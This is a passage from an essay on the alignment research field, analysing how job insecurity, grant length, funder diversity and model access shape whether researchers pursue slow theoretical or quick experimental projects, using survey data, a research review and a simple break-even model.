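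Before adjustment for shared authorship, the universities had 795 of these papers and the companies had 383. Safety and reliability made up about 18% of the companies' generative AI papers and 13% of the universities'. The companies increasingly focused on aligning and testing models before release, and only the universities still paid attention to ethics and bias.

A project's topic is a poor guide to how long the research will take to produce useful results. An alignment paper could be a three-month experiment or one stage of a ten-year agenda. A study of bias could take a week with a public model, or years if the researchers followed the same users.

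The study also leaves out most of the researchers relevant to agent foundations. It doesn't cover non-profits or independent researchers as groups. Strauss and colleagues also found papers in its main database by searching titles and abstracts for terms such as "language model", "GPT" and "transformer". That search could miss a theorem about agents in general, like Wentworth and Lorell's result on translating between concepts, even if a professor at one of the six universities had written it.

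One of their findings suggests that time alone isn't enough. Only 4% of the company papers and 6% of the university papers dealt with high-stakes problems in real use, such as persuasion, misinformation and medical advice. Some of these problems need long studies, because the effects of using a chatbot may build up over years. Tenured professors have time for such studies but lack the conversation logs and reports of safety failures, which the companies hold. Partnerships with the companies usually give academics only limited access, and the company may have to approve publication.

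### What alignment researchers said they preferred

AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* reports an older survey of about 125 alignment researchers, which used the research categories from the first Shallow review. Respondents were most enthusiastic about interpretability and evaluations (tests of what models can do and how they behave), less enthusiastic about using AI to solve alignment, and least enthusiastic about theory.

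AE Studio suspects that people prefer evaluations and interpretability because these fields allow visible, measurable and prestigious progress in the short term. This would fit the claim about tenure, but it is the company's guess, and none of the survey's seven main findings concerns how long people expected to stay in a job or how long their projects would take. AE Studio works on neglected approaches, so it has an interest in arguing that the popular ones are overrated. Interpretability also includes quick experiments as well as attempts to understand a whole network, so people who favor it don't necessarily favor short projects.

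The respondents generally didn't expect artificial general intelligence within five years. In the earlier model, someone who gave it a 50% chance of arriving in five years, and never expected to change jobs, would need a four-year project to be worth about 10.3 papers instead of 8, which is a fairly small increase. If the respondents' forecasts were no shorter than this, fear of running out of time probably doesn't explain why theory came last. They may have thought theory was less likely to work. Forecasts have changed since the survey, so a new survey could give a different result.

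The respondents were good at predicting which agendas their colleagues favoured, so a researcher who wanted to impress the next employer would have known that theoretical work was a risky choice. This fits Narayanan's argument that people choose projects to build a reputation, but it would also be true if everyone in the field sincerely doubted the value of theoretical work.

About 40% of the respondents had been in alignment for two years or more. *Methodology* estimates that the field is now growing by about 20% a year. At that rate, 69% of people would have been in the field that long if nobody left. The difference could mean that people leave quickly, but the field may have been growing faster when AE Studio ran the survey. The company also recruited almost all the respondents through posts on two forums, which may have reached a lot of newcomers. These figures also cover time in the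 field, which can include several jobs.

AE Studio published the anonymised survey answers, so anyone could analyse them further. The survey included standard questions about patience, which measure how much people prefer a smaller reward now to a larger one later. If impatient respondents also liked theory less, this would support a selection effect, while a weak link would make one less likely. The data can't show what would happen if the same person had a longer contract.

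### Funding that follows the researcher

Outside funding could let a lab researcher continue a long project after resigning. A theorist may own every idea in the project but still need a salary while working on it. A researcher studying a company's private models also needs access to those models or to similar ones.

The same funding makes researchers more likely to leave their labs. A researcher whose lab has shifted towards products might stay if the alternative were unemployment, but resign if a grant were available. More departures make long projects riskier, unless the grants also let those projects continue.

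The earlier model can show which effect is stronger. If *S* is the chance of staying four years and *Q* is the number of half-year papers someone could expect to finish before leaving, the break-even value of the four-year project is

*B* = [8*p* + (1 − *p*)*Q*] / [*p* + (1 − *p*)*S*]

At OpenAI's estimated leaving rate of 0.20 a year, the break-even value, *B*, is 11.7 papers if *p* is zero. If the availability of grants doubles the leaving rate to 0.40, *S* falls to 20%, *Q* falls to 3.6, and *B* rises to 17.9. But if the grants also save half of all interrupted projects (*p* = 0.5), *B* falls to 9.7. The two effects cancel out when *p* is about 0.25, so in this example outside funding encourages long projects only if it saves more than about a quarter of the projects that departures would otherwise end.

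Short grants might barely reach that level. Suppose someone leaves their job with two years of the project still to do and has a 50% chance of winning a first grant. With one-year grants and an 80% renewal rate, the chance of finishing is 0.5 × 0.8, or 40%. Six-month grants need three renewals at the same rate, which lowers the chance to about 26%. The funder might spend the same amount either way, but a researcher deciding whether to start the project would face much worse odds with six-month grants.

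The timing of the funder's decision also matters. The chance of winning a grant after resigning does little to reassure a researcher starting a four-year project. A funder could instead promise in advance to pay for the last two years of a lab researcher's project if the lab stopped supporting it. Even if the researcher never used the money, the promise would make the project safer to start.

Outside funders already pay for some slow research. Arb Research lists the UK AI Security Institute as the funder of work on asymptotic guarantees, which are attempts to prove that a safety method would work given enough data and computing power. The institute also funds quicker experimental work, such as removing dangerous knowledge from models. Arb lists Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, as a funder of experiments on detecting deception and steering models' behaviour, and of guaranteed-safe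 AI, an attempt to build systems whose outputs provably meet a safety specification. Coefficient Giving also funded the review.

These lists show that outside money doesn't go only to quick projects, but they don't show whether funders give people enough time. According to *Methodology*, the review doesn't collate funding figures. A funder can support an agenda for ten years through one-year grants without any researcher ever being sure of more than a year's funding. The page also mentions the institute's grant programme, the Alignment Project, and Coefficient Giving's request for proposals among other guides to the field. If applicants use such documents to decide what to propose, the topics funders choose could affect the balance between fast and slow research as much as grant length does.

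Having several possible funders also helps. Guaranteed-safe AI has at least five, while the review names only one for asymptotic guarantees. If each of five funders independently had a 50% chance of supporting a researcher, there would be a 97% chance that at least one would. Funders talk to each other and may share doubts, so the real advantage is probably smaller. The review also lists funders by agenda, and a particular researcher may have only one realistic source of money.

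### Access, computing power and selection

Lab researchers might choose shorter projects than outsiders even if everyone expected to stay equally long. A lab researcher can run experiments on the newest models with far more computing power than most outsiders can afford. It makes sense to use that advantage, and many of the experiments are quick. A theorist gains much less from working at a lab. If people worked where they had the best tools for their research, theory would end up outside the labs however long anyone's contract was.

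Interpretability is a useful check on this explanation because it needs access to a model's internals. If access to the newest models were essential, most of the people in the reverse-engineering row should be at labs, but nine of the 11 don't appear there. Outsiders can study small models or models that developers have released. The papers in that part of the review include one about a network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban and another about small language models. Anthropic has also published its circuit-tracing tools for others to use.

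So lack of access doesn't stop outsiders from working on ambitious interpretability, at least in its early stages. It may become a bigger obstacle later if the goal is to understand the most capable models and companies keep those private. A doctoral student who expected this might avoid the agenda even with five secure years to work on it.

Selection could explain much of the gap in theoretical research, since patient theorists are a poor match for labs that want fast, collaborative projects. People who accept uncertain grants to do theory must care about it a lot. Their patience could hide an effect of job insecurity, because less committed theorists may already have left for steadier jobs or never entered the field.

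The pattern also fits the earlier prediction that expecting to leave discourages long projects on company models more than long theoretical projects. The review doesn't record anyone's contract, so it can't be used to test this prediction.

Following people who change employers would remove some of the differences in temperament. But most people choose when and where they move, so moves they didn't choose are more informative.

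Demski lost his job at MIRI when it closed his team in June 2024, and he had no funding at first, so he had much less reason than before to count on several more years of paid research. If this insecurity had a strong effect on him, he should have moved to quicker projects. But Arb Research's 2025 review lists him under agent foundations and tiling agents, which is research on how an AI could modify itself without losing its goals. It also lists two of his essays on trust from that year. He had kept to a slow agenda for at least several months after losing his job, and probably for more than a year.

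This is one person who is unusually committed to the subject. A former colleague who had given up theory for a steady job running experiments wouldn't appear in the same part of the review. A fair test would need to trace everyone on the old team, including those who stopped publishing.
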